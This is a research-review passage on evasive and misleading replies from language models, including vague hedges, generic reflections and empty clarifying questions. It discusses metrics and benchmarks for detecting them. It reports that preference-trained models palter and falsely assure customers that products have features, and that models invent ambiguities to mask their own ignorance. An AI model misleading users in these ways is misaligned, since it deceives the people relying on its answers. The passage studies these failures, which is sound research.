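*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies vague language as part of a wider problem that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Of the paper's categories, weasel words are the closest to evasive hedges, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." Empty rhetoric is closer to generic reflection, although it usually praises a product, while a reflection repeats the user's feelings.

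They compared small Llama models before and after preference training, using a simulated shop, 100 assistant roles such as financial adviser or car salesperson, and a set of political questions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether each reply contained each kind of language. The table gives the increases they report after preference training.

| Category | Meaning | Shop | Assistant roles | Political questions |
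| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no useful content | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without support | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

In the shop experiment, a customer can see the prices of three products and asks the model about a feature. The model also has a list of specifications, which may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or not mention the feature. When the list didn't mention it, Llama-3-8b acknowledged the uncertainty 62.3% of the time before preference training and 9.7% afterwards. The share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. False assurances therefore replaced most of the lost admissions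 of uncertainty, and vagueness accounted for less of the change.

One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, a type known for deep blacks. Before preference training, the smaller Llama-2-7b replied that the list didn't specify the screen type for two of the televisions. After training, it wrote that these two "could potentially deliver" superior picture quality with deeper blacks. It didn't say that they have OLED screens, but a customer would probably conclude that they do. A hedge can therefore replace an admission of ignorance and make a claim sound better supported than it is.

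To see whether the model could still make the admission, Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs by turning each claim into a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of each option. They then calculated an index, $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief that a claim is true and whether it makes the claim. An index near 1 means that the claims hardly depend on the beliefs. Preference training raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the models had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

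That is some evidence of evasion, since the untrained model usually admitted the gap when given the same information. But this gap is easy to detect because it is visible in the specifications. A missing birthday is harder because the model has to detect the gap in its own memory.

The figures for weasel words alone are harder to interpret. The judge looked for vague wording without checking it against the model's knowledge, so an honest "may help in some cases" could be counted as weasel words. On political opinions, between 36% and 83% of replies from five larger models contained weasel words, but "it could be argued" may be a fair description of a contested issue. People agreed very little about what belonged in each category, although o3-mini matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. The rise across all three sets of questions is better supported than the exact rates, which come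 from models that are now old.

Vague wording also harmed customers in the shop less than other kinds of misleading language did. After preference training, weasel words had no clear effect on how well customers chose, while the harm from paltering (misleading people with true statements) nearly doubled.

### Replies that fit any message

Chatbots have used generic reflection from the start. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he described in 1966, matched patterns in what people typed and turned their words into replies. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) explains that in a psychiatric interview one participant can take on "the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". A psychiatrist who says "tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco" doesn't seem ignorant, because the patient assumes there is a reason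 for asking.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), which quotes the fishing fleet example, warns that Weizenbaum gave that account afterwards and that the title of the 1966 paper complicates it. But he had given much the same reason in print by 1967. Either way, the therapist role made it seem natural that the program never supplied a fact.

The excuse didn't always work. In a transcript from Seton Hill University, a user types "I suppose I am" and ELIZA responds "How long have you been?" because it found the words "I am" with nothing after them. The user answers "31 years", and ELIZA responds that it isn't sure it fully understands. Its response to the next remark is "Please go on", which could follow almost any message.

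Chatbots in later contests used similar tactics. The computer scientist Hector Levesque complained that the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass as human in conversation, is too easy to game because winning programs rely on bluster and misdirection. He proposed questions with definite answers that need some common sense, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Chatbots struggled with such questions at the 2018 Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, as transcripts published by AISB (2018) show. Told that a chicken roosting with a fox may be eaten, and asked what may be eaten, one chatbot answered that fruit, a meal and a bamboo are eaten, then asked whether it had passed the test. Asked for the third angle of a triangle, it gave a garbled admission that it had no idea and scored zero, the same as for a nonsensical answer about shaking hands.

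Neural dialogue systems, which learned to reply from millions of recorded exchanges, could use even "I don't know" as a generic reply. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles. Its top reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know." This sounds like an admission of ignorance, but the system produced it because it was common in the subtitles and could follow almost anything.

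They traced this to the rule for choosing replies. The system looked for the reply $T$ with the highest probability given the message $S$, written $p(T \mid S)$, which favours safe phrases. They added the reverse probability, that of the message given the reply, and chose the $T$ that maximised

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reverse direction counts. "I don't know" does badly on the added term because it gives so little indication of what came before. On Twitter conversations, this raised the share of distinct word pairs in the replies from 10.7% to 27.0%, and the replies also came closer to what people had written.

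Current models rarely use stock phrases of that kind, but emotion in a conversation can still lead them to leave out information. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. Someone frightened by a test result may therefore get less of the information they asked for. This is only indirect evidence of evasion, because it doesn't show that the models lacked the information or replaced it with a reflection.

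### A substitution test

Li and colleagues' reverse probability suggests a simple test for generic replies. It is a proposal here, not an established method. Show a reader the model's reply and ten messages, one of which is the original, and ask which message the reply answers. With ten equally common messages $m_1, \dots, m_{10}$ and a reply $r$, an ideal reader's probability for message $i$ is

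$$p(m_i \mid r) = \frac{p(r \mid m_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} p(r \mid m_j)}.$$

Suppose ten messages each ask for a different date, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, a visa deadline or a court hearing. The reply "It sounds as though this date matters to you" is about equally likely after each of them, so a reader has a 10% chance of picking the message it answered. If a reply suits two of the messages equally and none of the others, the chance is 50%. If the reply is "I don't know when Adam Kalai was born, but his website may say", the reader can identify the message immediately.

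The ten messages need to be on the same subject. If the other nine were about cooking, the word "date" alone would identify the birthday question, so an empty reply would look specific.

Copying is a bigger problem. If a user writes that their brother hasn't called since March and asks whether he is legally entitled to sell their late mother's house, a model could reply, "So your brother hasn't called since March." Any reader could match that reply to the message, even though it doesn't answer the question. One remedy is to blank out whatever the reply copies from the message and run the test again. Here that would leave only "So...", which would fit all ten.

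A bare "I don't know" also fails the test, even when it is the most honest reply available, so the test detects generic replies, not evasive ones. To look for evasion, researchers could compare a model's replies to questions it can answer with its replies to similar questions it can't. If generic reflections cluster on the questions it can't answer, and the model replies "I don't know" when offered that option, the reflections are probably replacing that reply.

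Some messages call for a reflection. A user who writes "My dog died this morning and I don't want advice" hasn't asked for a fact, so the model has no ignorance to hide. Weizenbaum's psychiatrist is in a similar position, because what matters is the patient's own account of the fishing fleet. A good reflection would still do well on the substitution test, because it would respond to something specific about the dog or the morning.

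## How to test whether a question seeks information

A clarifying question is useful to the extent that the user's reply would reduce the model's uncertainty about the answer. The question's wording doesn't show this, so the substitution test, which looks at wording, isn't enough.

### The part a reply can remove

Let $x$ be the request, $y$ the answer the user wants, $q$ the model's question and $r$ the user's reply. Before asking, the model's uncertainty is the entropy $H(y \mid x)$. After a particular reply it is $H(y \mid x, q, r)$. Nobody knows in advance which reply will come, so we average over the possible replies, weighting each by its probability. The expected information gain is the difference:

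$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_r p(r \mid x, q)\, H(y \mid x, q, r).$$

The total uncertainty about the answer equals the uncertainty that the reply is expected to remove plus the uncertainty expected to remain. If a question is empty, the reply is expected to remove none.

The formula has a second form, which helps to explain why a question fails. The uncertainty about the reply and the answer together is the same whichever of them we learn first, and from this it follows that

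$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(r \mid x, q) - H(r \mid x, q, y).$$

A question is informative only if the reply is hard to predict and would be easier to predict for someone who knew the answer to the user's original question. "Which Adam Kalai do you mean?" has no information gain when the model already knows who the user means, because the reply is predictable. The reply to "What do you need the date for?" is hard to predict, but knowing the birthday wouldn't make it any easier, so the two terms cancel out and the gain is again zero.

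Both forms assume that asking doesn't change the model's probabilities and that the model updates them consistently after the reply. Under those assumptions, the expected gain is never negative, although a surprising reply can leave the model less certain.

### Three worked cases

In the carryforward case, with both years equally likely, the reply "2019" reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to zero, so the model should ask.

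In the birthday example, suppose the model knows who the user means and has four equally likely guesses at the date. The entropy is $-4 \times 0.25 \log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits. Whatever the user says about Adam Kalai, the four dates stay equally likely and the entropy stays at 2 bits, so the model should admit that it doesn't know the date.

For "Gimme Shelter", suppose the model has two possible names for the singer on the recording and two different names for the singer on the tour, all equally likely. Its uncertainty is also 2 bits. If the user says "the recording", two names remain, and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. The model should ask, but also warn the user: "Do you mean the recording or the tour? I'm not certain of the singer on either."

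| Request | Possible answers | Before | After | Gain | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carryforward | Two meanings, one known figure for each | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Ask |
| Birthday | One meaning, four guesses | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Admit ignorance |
| "Gimme Shelter" | Two meanings, two guesses for each | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | Ask and warn |

The birthday and the song have the same total uncertainty but call for different responses, so a model can't use the total to decide whether to ask. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) faced this problem in *CLAIM*, where they used disagreement between several language models as a sign that a request needed clarifying. The models disagreed about some requests that were answerable under reasonable assumptions, and agreed about others that lacked essential information. The researchers therefore added one model to check the request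 itself for missing information and another to resolve any conflict between the two signals.

### When a gain is worth the trouble

A question can also produce information gain without helping the user. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 64 singers for each version of "Gimme Shelter". The user's reply reduces the uncertainty from 7 bits to 6. That is the same 1-bit gain as in the carryforward case, but the model's best guess still has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right, up from 1 in 128.

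Value of information measures the effect on the outcome instead. Let $U(a)$ be the expected usefulness of an action $a$, such as giving an answer or saying "I don't know", and let $U(a \mid r)$ be its usefulness after the reply $r$. If asking costs $c$, the net value of a question is

$$V(q) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, q)\, \max_a U(a \mid r) \;-\; \max_a U(a) \;-\; c.$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, a wrong answer loses 0.5 and asking a question loses 0.1. In the carryforward case, guessing now is worth $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and answering after the reply is worth 1, so asking has a net value of $1 - 0.25 - 0.1 = 0.65$. For the birthday, a guess is worth $-0.125$ both before and after the reply, so "I don't know" is the best answer either way and asking loses 0.1. For the song, "I don't know" is the best answer before the reply, but a guess is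 worth 0.25 after it, so asking has a net value of $0.25 - 0.1 = 0.15$. With 64 names for each version, asking loses 0.1, as it does for the birthday.

Whether the model should ask about the song also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer loses a whole point, the guess after the reply is worth nothing, and the model should say "I don't know" at once, even though the question's information gain would still be 1 bit.

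*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant built around this idea. In the paper's question-answering experiments, REVOIR keeps five weighted hypotheses about what the user means. It drafts five candidate questions, simulates the user's reply to each under every hypothesis, and estimates how good its answer would then be. It asks only if the best question, after penalties, scores higher than answering immediately. Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, beyond which the penalty grows with length.

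They also prove a version of a familiar result in decision theory: if the available answers stay the same, the best choice after a reply is on average at least as good as the best choice before it. Intuitively, this is because the assistant can always ignore the reply. So if there is no penalty for asking, an empty question rates as highly as responding straight away, and nothing discourages a model from asking it. Even a small penalty makes responding straight away the better choice.

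Information gain is a special case of REVOIR that counts only how certain the assistant is about the user's intention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this variant with the same penalties for messages. Using the small Llama-3.1-8B model on ambiguous search questions, the variant asked up to 9.1 questions per conversation, and its best correctness score was 0.540 out of 1. REVOIR reached 0.553 with 5.6 questions, and answering without asking any scored 0.495. The differences in correctness are modest, but they show that a model can keep becoming more certain about the user without giving better answers.

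The difference was larger in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%. REVOIR also asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

However, only the user can supply preferences, so the kitchen experiments include few gaps in the model's own knowledge, such as not knowing someone's birthday. In the search-question experiments, REVOIR scores its draft answers on whether they address the user's supposed intention and leave nothing out, with no correct answer to check them against. It would probably avoid asking "Which Adam Kalai?", but a made-up birthday could score well. A test for evasive questions needs $U(a)$ to reflect whether the answer is likely to be true, and needs "I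 don't know" among the available actions.

### Estimating the gain by imagining the reply

To calculate the expected gain from a question before asking it, a model needs some idea of how the user might answer. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write possible clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" means the US. They added each clarification to the request separately, sampled ten answers to each version and grouped the answers by meaning.

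Suppose there are two clarifications, the US and France. If all ten answers for the US name one person and all ten for France name another, the combined answers have an entropy of 1 bit but each set has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity. If instead the answers split evenly between the same two names under both clarifications, the combined entropy is still 1 bit, but each set also has an entropy of 1 bit. Clarifying the question then removes none of the uncertainty, because the model doesn't know the answer.

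They tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real Google searches that annotators had labelled as ambiguous or clear. When an ambiguous question was paired with a clear one, the ambiguity part of the entropy was higher for the ambiguous question 71.7% of the time. An existing measure based on total entropy was higher for the ambiguous question 54.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

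The figure rose to 89.8% when the annotators' clarifications replaced the generated ones, so most of the method's errors came from generating the wrong clarifications. Even clear questions had an average ambiguity score of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones, so the model found differences in meaning where the annotators had found none. The score dropped sharply, as it should, when Hou and colleagues ran the method again on requests they had already clarified.

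The uncertainty that remains after clarification is not purely ignorance either. Hou and colleagues point out that treating it as ignorance assumes ambiguity is the only uncertainty in the request itself. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) argues for three parts instead of two, separating the randomness of choosing words from ambiguity and knowledge gaps. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) infers the source from the spread of answers to the original request, without imagined clarifications, and tries to identify the missing fact.

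### Showing a model its own answers

Baan and colleagues set out four conditions under which a clarifying question is worth asking:

1. Without it, the model's answer would be wrong.
2. The question is relevant, and the user is able to answer it.
3. The model couldn't get the right answer without the reply, for instance by searching.
4. The model has the facts to answer once the request is clear.

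The fourth condition distinguishes the carryforward example from the birthday example. Experiments with AmbigQA questions suggest that the first condition is often met and that the fourth often isn't.

Their method, Belief-Augmented Generation, uses the sampled answers as evidence about which response is best. The model first answers the request ten times. A new prompt then shows it the request and its ten answers, and tells it to answer if the answers agree. If they reflect different readings of the request, it should ask the user which one they meant. If they contradict each other on the facts, it should abstain. When the model asks, a simulated user replies, and the model can then answer ten more times and repeat the process, this time choosing only between answering and abstaining.

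By default, the six models asked or abstained on only 3% of questions. With the full method and the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy on the questions they answered rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Much of this gain came from abstaining, which removes a question from the accuracy calculation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 60.2%, mainly because it declined to answer questions it would have got wrong.

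The simulated users had access to some reference answers, but this hardly explains these results. Their replies contained the reference answer for only 1.7% of clarifying questions, and in some of those cases the model's question had already mentioned it.

Baan and colleagues then measured how much the entropy of the answers fell after a clarification. The table shows this drop alongside the accuracy of each model's direct answers, with and without the ambiguity.

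| Model | Accuracy as written | Accuracy when disambiguated | Fall in entropy after clarifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 68.7% | 54% |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3% | 49.6% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 36.3% | 14% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 25.2% | 1.7% |

Clarification helped most where the model already had a lot of knowledge. OLMo3-7B gained almost nothing in either column because it lacked the facts to answer most questions under any reading. Qwen3-8B's answers became 16% less uncertain, but disambiguation hardly improved their accuracy. The two columns cover different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reply can make a model's answers more consistent without making them much more accurate.

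The choice between asking and abstaining was the weakest part of the method. Overall, 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous. When the models had seen their ten answers, between 55.1% and 63.9% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, averaged over the three prompts. That is hardly better than picking questions at random. Four of the six models chose better when they saw only the request and the instructions. Of the questions Gemini chose to clarify, 76.7% were ambiguous without the ten answers and 63.9% with them.

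The models' choices did track difficulty. Qwen3-8B mostly asked for clarification on questions it couldn't answer correctly. When it answered directly, it was right on 57.2% of the questions it later chose to answer, 13.2% of those it chose to clarify and 8.6% of those it chose to decline. Ambiguity can't explain the gap, because ambiguous questions were about equally common in all three groups.

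AmbigQA's labels are imperfect, so the exact shares are uncertain. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which is labelled as ambiguous because annotators wrote separate versions of the question for different years. But "latest" has only one answer at any given time. Such errors could hide some skill at recognising ambiguity, but they wouldn't explain why seeing the ten answers made most models choose worse.

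### Why an invented ambiguity passes the test

Baan and colleagues describe how this happens. A model's ten answers may name different actors for the same film role. When asked to make sense of these answers, the model sometimes invents several adaptations of the film, each with a different actor, and asks the user which one they mean. This question presents the model's conflicting guesses as an ambiguity in the user's request.

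One of the three prompts encouraged this by telling the model to group its answers and think of a reading of the request that would lead to each group. According to Baan and colleagues, the models could almost always come up with such a reading, so they often asked for clarification.

This exposes a weakness in expected information gain. Suppose the model has three equally likely actors and assumes a separate adaptation for each. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. It predicts that the user will pick an adaptation, which would leave one actor, so the expected gain is all 1.58 bits. By that calculation, this is a better question than "2018 or 2019?" But if the user replies that there is only one film, the three actors are still equally likely and the actual gain is zero.

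A test therefore has to compare the expected gain with the gain after a real reply. Yang and colleagues do something similar when they choose questions for training data. They measure the entropy of several models' answers before and after a simulated user replies, and keep the question that lowers it most. To detect empty questions, a rule like this also needs a minimum reduction, because all the candidates could be empty.

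But a fall in entropy can mislead too. The user might assume that the model knows more about films than they do and reply "the most recent one, I suppose". The model then settles on one actor and its uncertainty drops to zero, even though that answer may be wrong.

When testers know the correct answer $y^*$, they can avoid this by measuring how much more probable the reply makes it:

$$G = \log_2 p(y^* \mid x, q, r) - \log_2 p(y^* \mid x).$$

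In the carryforward case, the probability of the right figure rises from 0.5 to 1, so $G$ is 1 bit. In the birthday case, the probability of the right answer stays at 0.25, so $G$ is zero. If the film conversation lowers the probability of the right actor from a third to 1%, $G$ is about $-5$ bits, even though the entropy has fallen. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses the same measure as a training reward, but for the user's true goal instead of the answer. If testers measured the goal instead, "What do you need the date for?" could pass.

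Part of any change may also come from the conversation getting longer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared informative hints with placebo hints that contained nothing useful. In a guessing game, models' confidence that their own answer was true rose by an average of 14.1 points after an informative hint and 5.6 points after a placebo. The rise after the placebo was statistically significant for two of four models. A fair test would therefore subtract the gain after an uninformative reply, such as "yes, that one", from the gain after an informative one.

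Comparing the two gains also helps to explain why a model asked an empty question. If the expected gain is high and the real gain is zero, the model probably invented an ambiguity, provided that the user understood the question and replied sensibly. If the expected gain was already near zero, evasion is a better explanation. This isn't proof, because researchers calculate the expected gain from samples that the model may not use when it chooses its reply. Baan and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B and Gemini couldn't see their ten answers, their decisions to ask or abstain didn't follow the entropy of those answers. A model can have a measurable knowledge gap that doesn't affect its choice, in which case it may not have been able to admit the gap.

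### Filtering out meanings the model can't use

Some invented meanings can be removed before the user sees the question. Tang and colleagues distinguish the meanings a request has from the ones a particular model can answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has at least two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both should ask which film the user means. They say it should give the answer it knows if it knows only one, and abstain if it knows neither.

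To test a model's knowledge, their method prompts it six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer on the list, the model writes a more specific question that should lead only to that answer. It then answers the specific question ten times without seeing where it came from. If at least six of the ten attempts give the original answer, it stays on the list. A random guess at an actor will usually fail this check, because the model is likely to name somebody else the next time.

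The effect is clearest for requests that have only one meaning. On 100 such requests, the small model Qwen3-4B ended up with the right list, containing one answer or none, 68% of the time, compared with 37% for an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' method. GPT-5.5 made fewer of these mistakes to begin with, and all the methods scored between 84% and 86%.

Tang and colleagues also tested Belief-Augmented Generation by their own standard, which counts a clarifying question as right only when the model could answer at least two meanings of the user's question. In most settings, the method was little better at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining than a rule that always makes the same choice. This fits Baan and colleagues' results, in which a high share of the questions the models chose to clarify were already clear.

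The filter passes a wrong answer if the model gives it every time, and it would also pass an invented adaptation that the model consistently associates with one actor. The rule for models that know only one answer is also debatable. A model may know that there was a 1967 film without knowing its cast. If it replies only "Scarlett Johansson", a user who meant the older film gets a wrong answer with no warning. It would be better to reply "In the 2016 film it was Scarlett Johansson, but I don't know about the 1967 one", which requires no question.

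### Checks on behaviour

Some checks need only the text of a few conversations, with no probabilities.

One test is whether the user could answer the question. "Do you mean the Adam Kalai who was born in June?" fails because the user would already need to know the fact they asked for. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tests clarifying questions before long web searches. Its simulated user had no usable reply to 60% to 70% of single questions, many of which may have sounded reasonable. The rate is probably lower for real users, since the simulated user could rely only on a written description of its goal.

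Strict simulators can also make a question look worse than it is. One request from Baan and colleagues' simulated user was about the breed of the dog in the television series *Midsomer Murders*. The model interpreted it as a request for the dog's name and asked which of two detectives the user had in mind. The simulator replied "I don't know", as its instructions required. A real user would probably have said they meant the breed, so the misdirected question would have cleared up the misunderstanding. The simulated user in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) is even stricter and replies "irrelevant" to any question that differs in meaning from the expected one.

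Testers can also check whether the model's final answer depends on the reply. They make two copies of the conversation after the model's question, reply "2018" in one and "2019" in the other, and compare the answers. The carryforward figure should change. One answer to each reply isn't enough, though, because a model that guesses birthdays will produce different dates even when the reply is the same. Testers should sample perhaps ten answers to each reply and check whether answers to different replies differ more than answers to the same reply, which roughly measures the information gain.

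If a model's answer stays the same after the user replies, its question may still have been a good one, because the model can ignore the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck. Baan and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave Gemini disambiguated questions. It gave a correct answer for the intended meaning 68.7% of the time and for at least one of the possible meanings 74.2% of the time, so in about one case in twenty it answered a meaning that the question had ruled out.

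Testers can also make the request specific from the start and see whether the model still asks. If a user writes "Who was the female singer on the recorded version of Gimme Shelter?", the model has no reason to ask whether they mean the recording or the tour. If it asks anyway, it may just be doing so out of habit, so testers also need to try equally specific requests that it can answer. If it asks about those too, the problem is how it interprets requests. If it asks only when it lacks the answer, it is asking because of a knowledge gap, and testers can explicitly offer "I don't know" as an option to see whether the model chooses it.

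## Do models blame the request for their own ignorance?

Most models hardly ever ask clarifying questions unprompted, so they can rarely use them to hide ignorance. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten GPT, Claude and Qwen models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 425 clear and 575 ambiguous. They told each model to answer the questions and had another model check whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Separately, they told the same ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

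Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When they had to answer the same questions, the ten models asked for clarification between 0.2% and 4.9% of the time, and none openly refused more than 1.7% of them.

Su and Cardie give the models too much credit when they conclude that the models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. Much of the apparent awareness is a tendency to answer "ambiguous" whenever someone raises the possibility, since the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o applied the label to 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones. If we average each model's accuracy on the two groups, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%.

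The clear questions are better evidence about ignorance. Qwen2.5-7B got only 25.9% of them right, yet it never asked for clarification or openly refused to answer. GPT-4.1 got almost a third wrong and never asked for clarification either. As in Sadi and colleagues' experiment, ignorance mostly led to wrong answers. The models were instructed to answer, so they may ask more often in ordinary conversation.

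Two models did ask needless questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, and Qwen2.5-14B did so on 2.8% and 1.9%. (One table in the paper lists the Claude models as version 4.5, so the version is uncertain.) When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the rates on clear questions fell to 0.5% and 0.2%. The passages supply facts but don't clarify what the user meant, so a lack of facts may have prompted most of the needless questions.

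Su and Cardie prefer the explanation that the passages make any question look answerable. Haiku also asked less about ambiguous questions once it had the passages, although that rate only halved. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, since 5.4% of 425 questions is about 23.

### What models blame when they have to choose

Liu and colleagues' ConfuseBench, which sorts failures by what would fix them, gives a very different impression. The model must choose between asking the user, searching for documents and reasoning for longer, and its choice shows what it treats as the cause of its difficulty.

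The test has 650 cases, 130 from each of five collections. Two collections contain general questions, two contain specialist or technical questions, and one contains tasks that need software tools. Of the 130 cases from each collection, 50 are ambiguous, 50 lack a document, and 30 were too hard for the model that Liu and colleagues used to build the test.

The AmbigQA questions were already ambiguous. To make the other requests vague, Liu and colleagues converted each one into a diagram of its meaning, which shows who does what to whom. GPT-4o then deleted details or loosened the connections and turned the diagram back into a question. The result still had to be something a person might ask.

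The table shows how often each model chose the right remedy for each kind of case. The last column shows how often the request was ambiguous when the model chose to ask the user.

| Model | Ambiguous request | Missing document | Limited ability | Right when it chose "ambiguous" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 19% | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 7% | 16% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70% | 39% | 17% | 43% |
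| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 12% | 2% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 12% | 14% | 41% |

The high figures in the first column are misleading, because a model that called every case ambiguous would score 100% there. It would be right 38% of the time, since 50 of every 130 cases are ambiguous. The six models were right 39% to 43% of the time, so their choice to ask the user was almost unrelated to whether the request was ambiguous. Based on its figures, GPT-4o also blamed the request in about two thirds of the cases that a clarification couldn't fix.

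In one such case, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the accompanying document is about yoga classes in London. The request is clear, but a model may reply "Are you referring to London?" Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the document than on the request, and interprets the user's intention to fit the information it has. Replying "No, New York" doesn't help, because the model still has no New York classes to offer.

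Weaker models generally blamed the request more. Tang and colleagues count only the meanings that a model can answer. By that standard, weaker models should blame the request less, because smaller models can usually answer fewer of its meanings.

ConfuseBench doesn't show that models would rather blame the user than admit ignorance, because "I don't know" wasn't one of the choices. A model with no idea why it was stuck might reasonably ask the user, since users can often help. The models' answers also depended on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues added three worked examples, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, while Llama-3-70B's fell from 41% to 38%. All six models are now old, and the benchmark assigns each case only one cause, although real failures can have several.

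### Testing the follow-up question

Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model write a follow-up question before it chose a cause. They then looked at what kind of answer that question had.

Suppose a user asks for the best yoga class "in my city" and the model's follow-up question is "Which city are you referring to?" The researchers give the model a made-up answer, "New York", and ask for a different one. The model can easily answer "London", so the question has several acceptable answers and only the user can choose between them. If the follow-up is "Find the yoga classes in New York", a model that doesn't know any will tend to repeat the answer it was given. That suggests the question is factual and has a fixed answer, so the model should search. If the follow-up only rephrases the original request, the model probably hasn't understood it and should reason for longer.

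This is the uniqueness test, which they used when two simpler judgements of the follow-up question disagreed. They justify working from the follow-up question $q$ instead of the request $x$ with a bound. For ambiguity it is

$$|U_a(q) - U_a(x)| \le -\log p(q^* \mid x, d, \theta),$$

where $U_a$ is the uncertainty due to ambiguity, $d$ the documents, $\theta$ the model and $q^*$ the ideal follow-up question. If the model would write the ideal question half the time, the two uncertainties differ by at most 1 bit. If it would do so one time in sixteen, they can differ by 4 bits, which is too much for the follow-up to be a useful guide.

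With the test, GPT-4o's reported accuracy at identifying the cause rose from 49.4% to 60.6%, and the average quality of its final answers rose from 0.68 to 0.76 out of 1. When it attributed the problem to the request, it was right 64% of the time, up from 41%. But it identified only 36% of the ambiguous requests, down from 76%. It identified 31% of the cases caused by limited ability, up from 20%. Most of the improvement was in identifying missing documents, which rose from 19% to 62%.

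The improvement in overall accuracy is doubtful, because the paper's overall figures don't match its success rates for the three causes. Weighted by the number of cases, those rates give GPT-4o an accuracy of about 41% before the change and 45% after. The method clearly makes GPT-4o blame the request less often, but may not make it much better at finding the cause.

The uniqueness test also relies on a model repeating a planted answer when it hasn't learned the fact, which often won't happen with birthdays. DeepSeek-V3, whose guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday varied, could easily output "15 June" if someone planted "3 July". The test would then classify the date as something for the user to decide.

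Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better follow-up questions. Their method, InteractDPO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. During training, the model writes a question, receives a document or a simulated user's reply, and then attempts an answer. In each pair, the question that leads to a good answer counts as the better one.

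The small model wrote the questions and GPT-4o handled everything else. With InteractDPO, reported accuracy at identifying the cause rose from 54.3% to 60.6%, the same as when GPT-4o wrote its own questions. Ordinary DPO reached 58.5%, and a version in which a language model judged the questions reached 59.2%. InteractDPO's advantage is small, but its principle is sound, because an empty question can sound good to a judge and still fail to produce a better answer. However, a user simulated by GPT-4o is more cooperative than many real users.

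### Newer models that can blame themselves

UA-Bench, a test by Ren and colleagues, lets a model answer, blame the question (data uncertainty) or blame itself (model uncertainty). ConfuseBench leaves out the last option. UA-Bench has more than 3,500 questions. Some need facts that most models lack, some are olympiad mathematics, and some have no answer because they are subjective or omit a necessary number. Ren and colleagues tested 18 models, counting some twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

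They scored each kind of blame with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of relevant cases the model found with the share of its labels that were right. The table shows some of the results.

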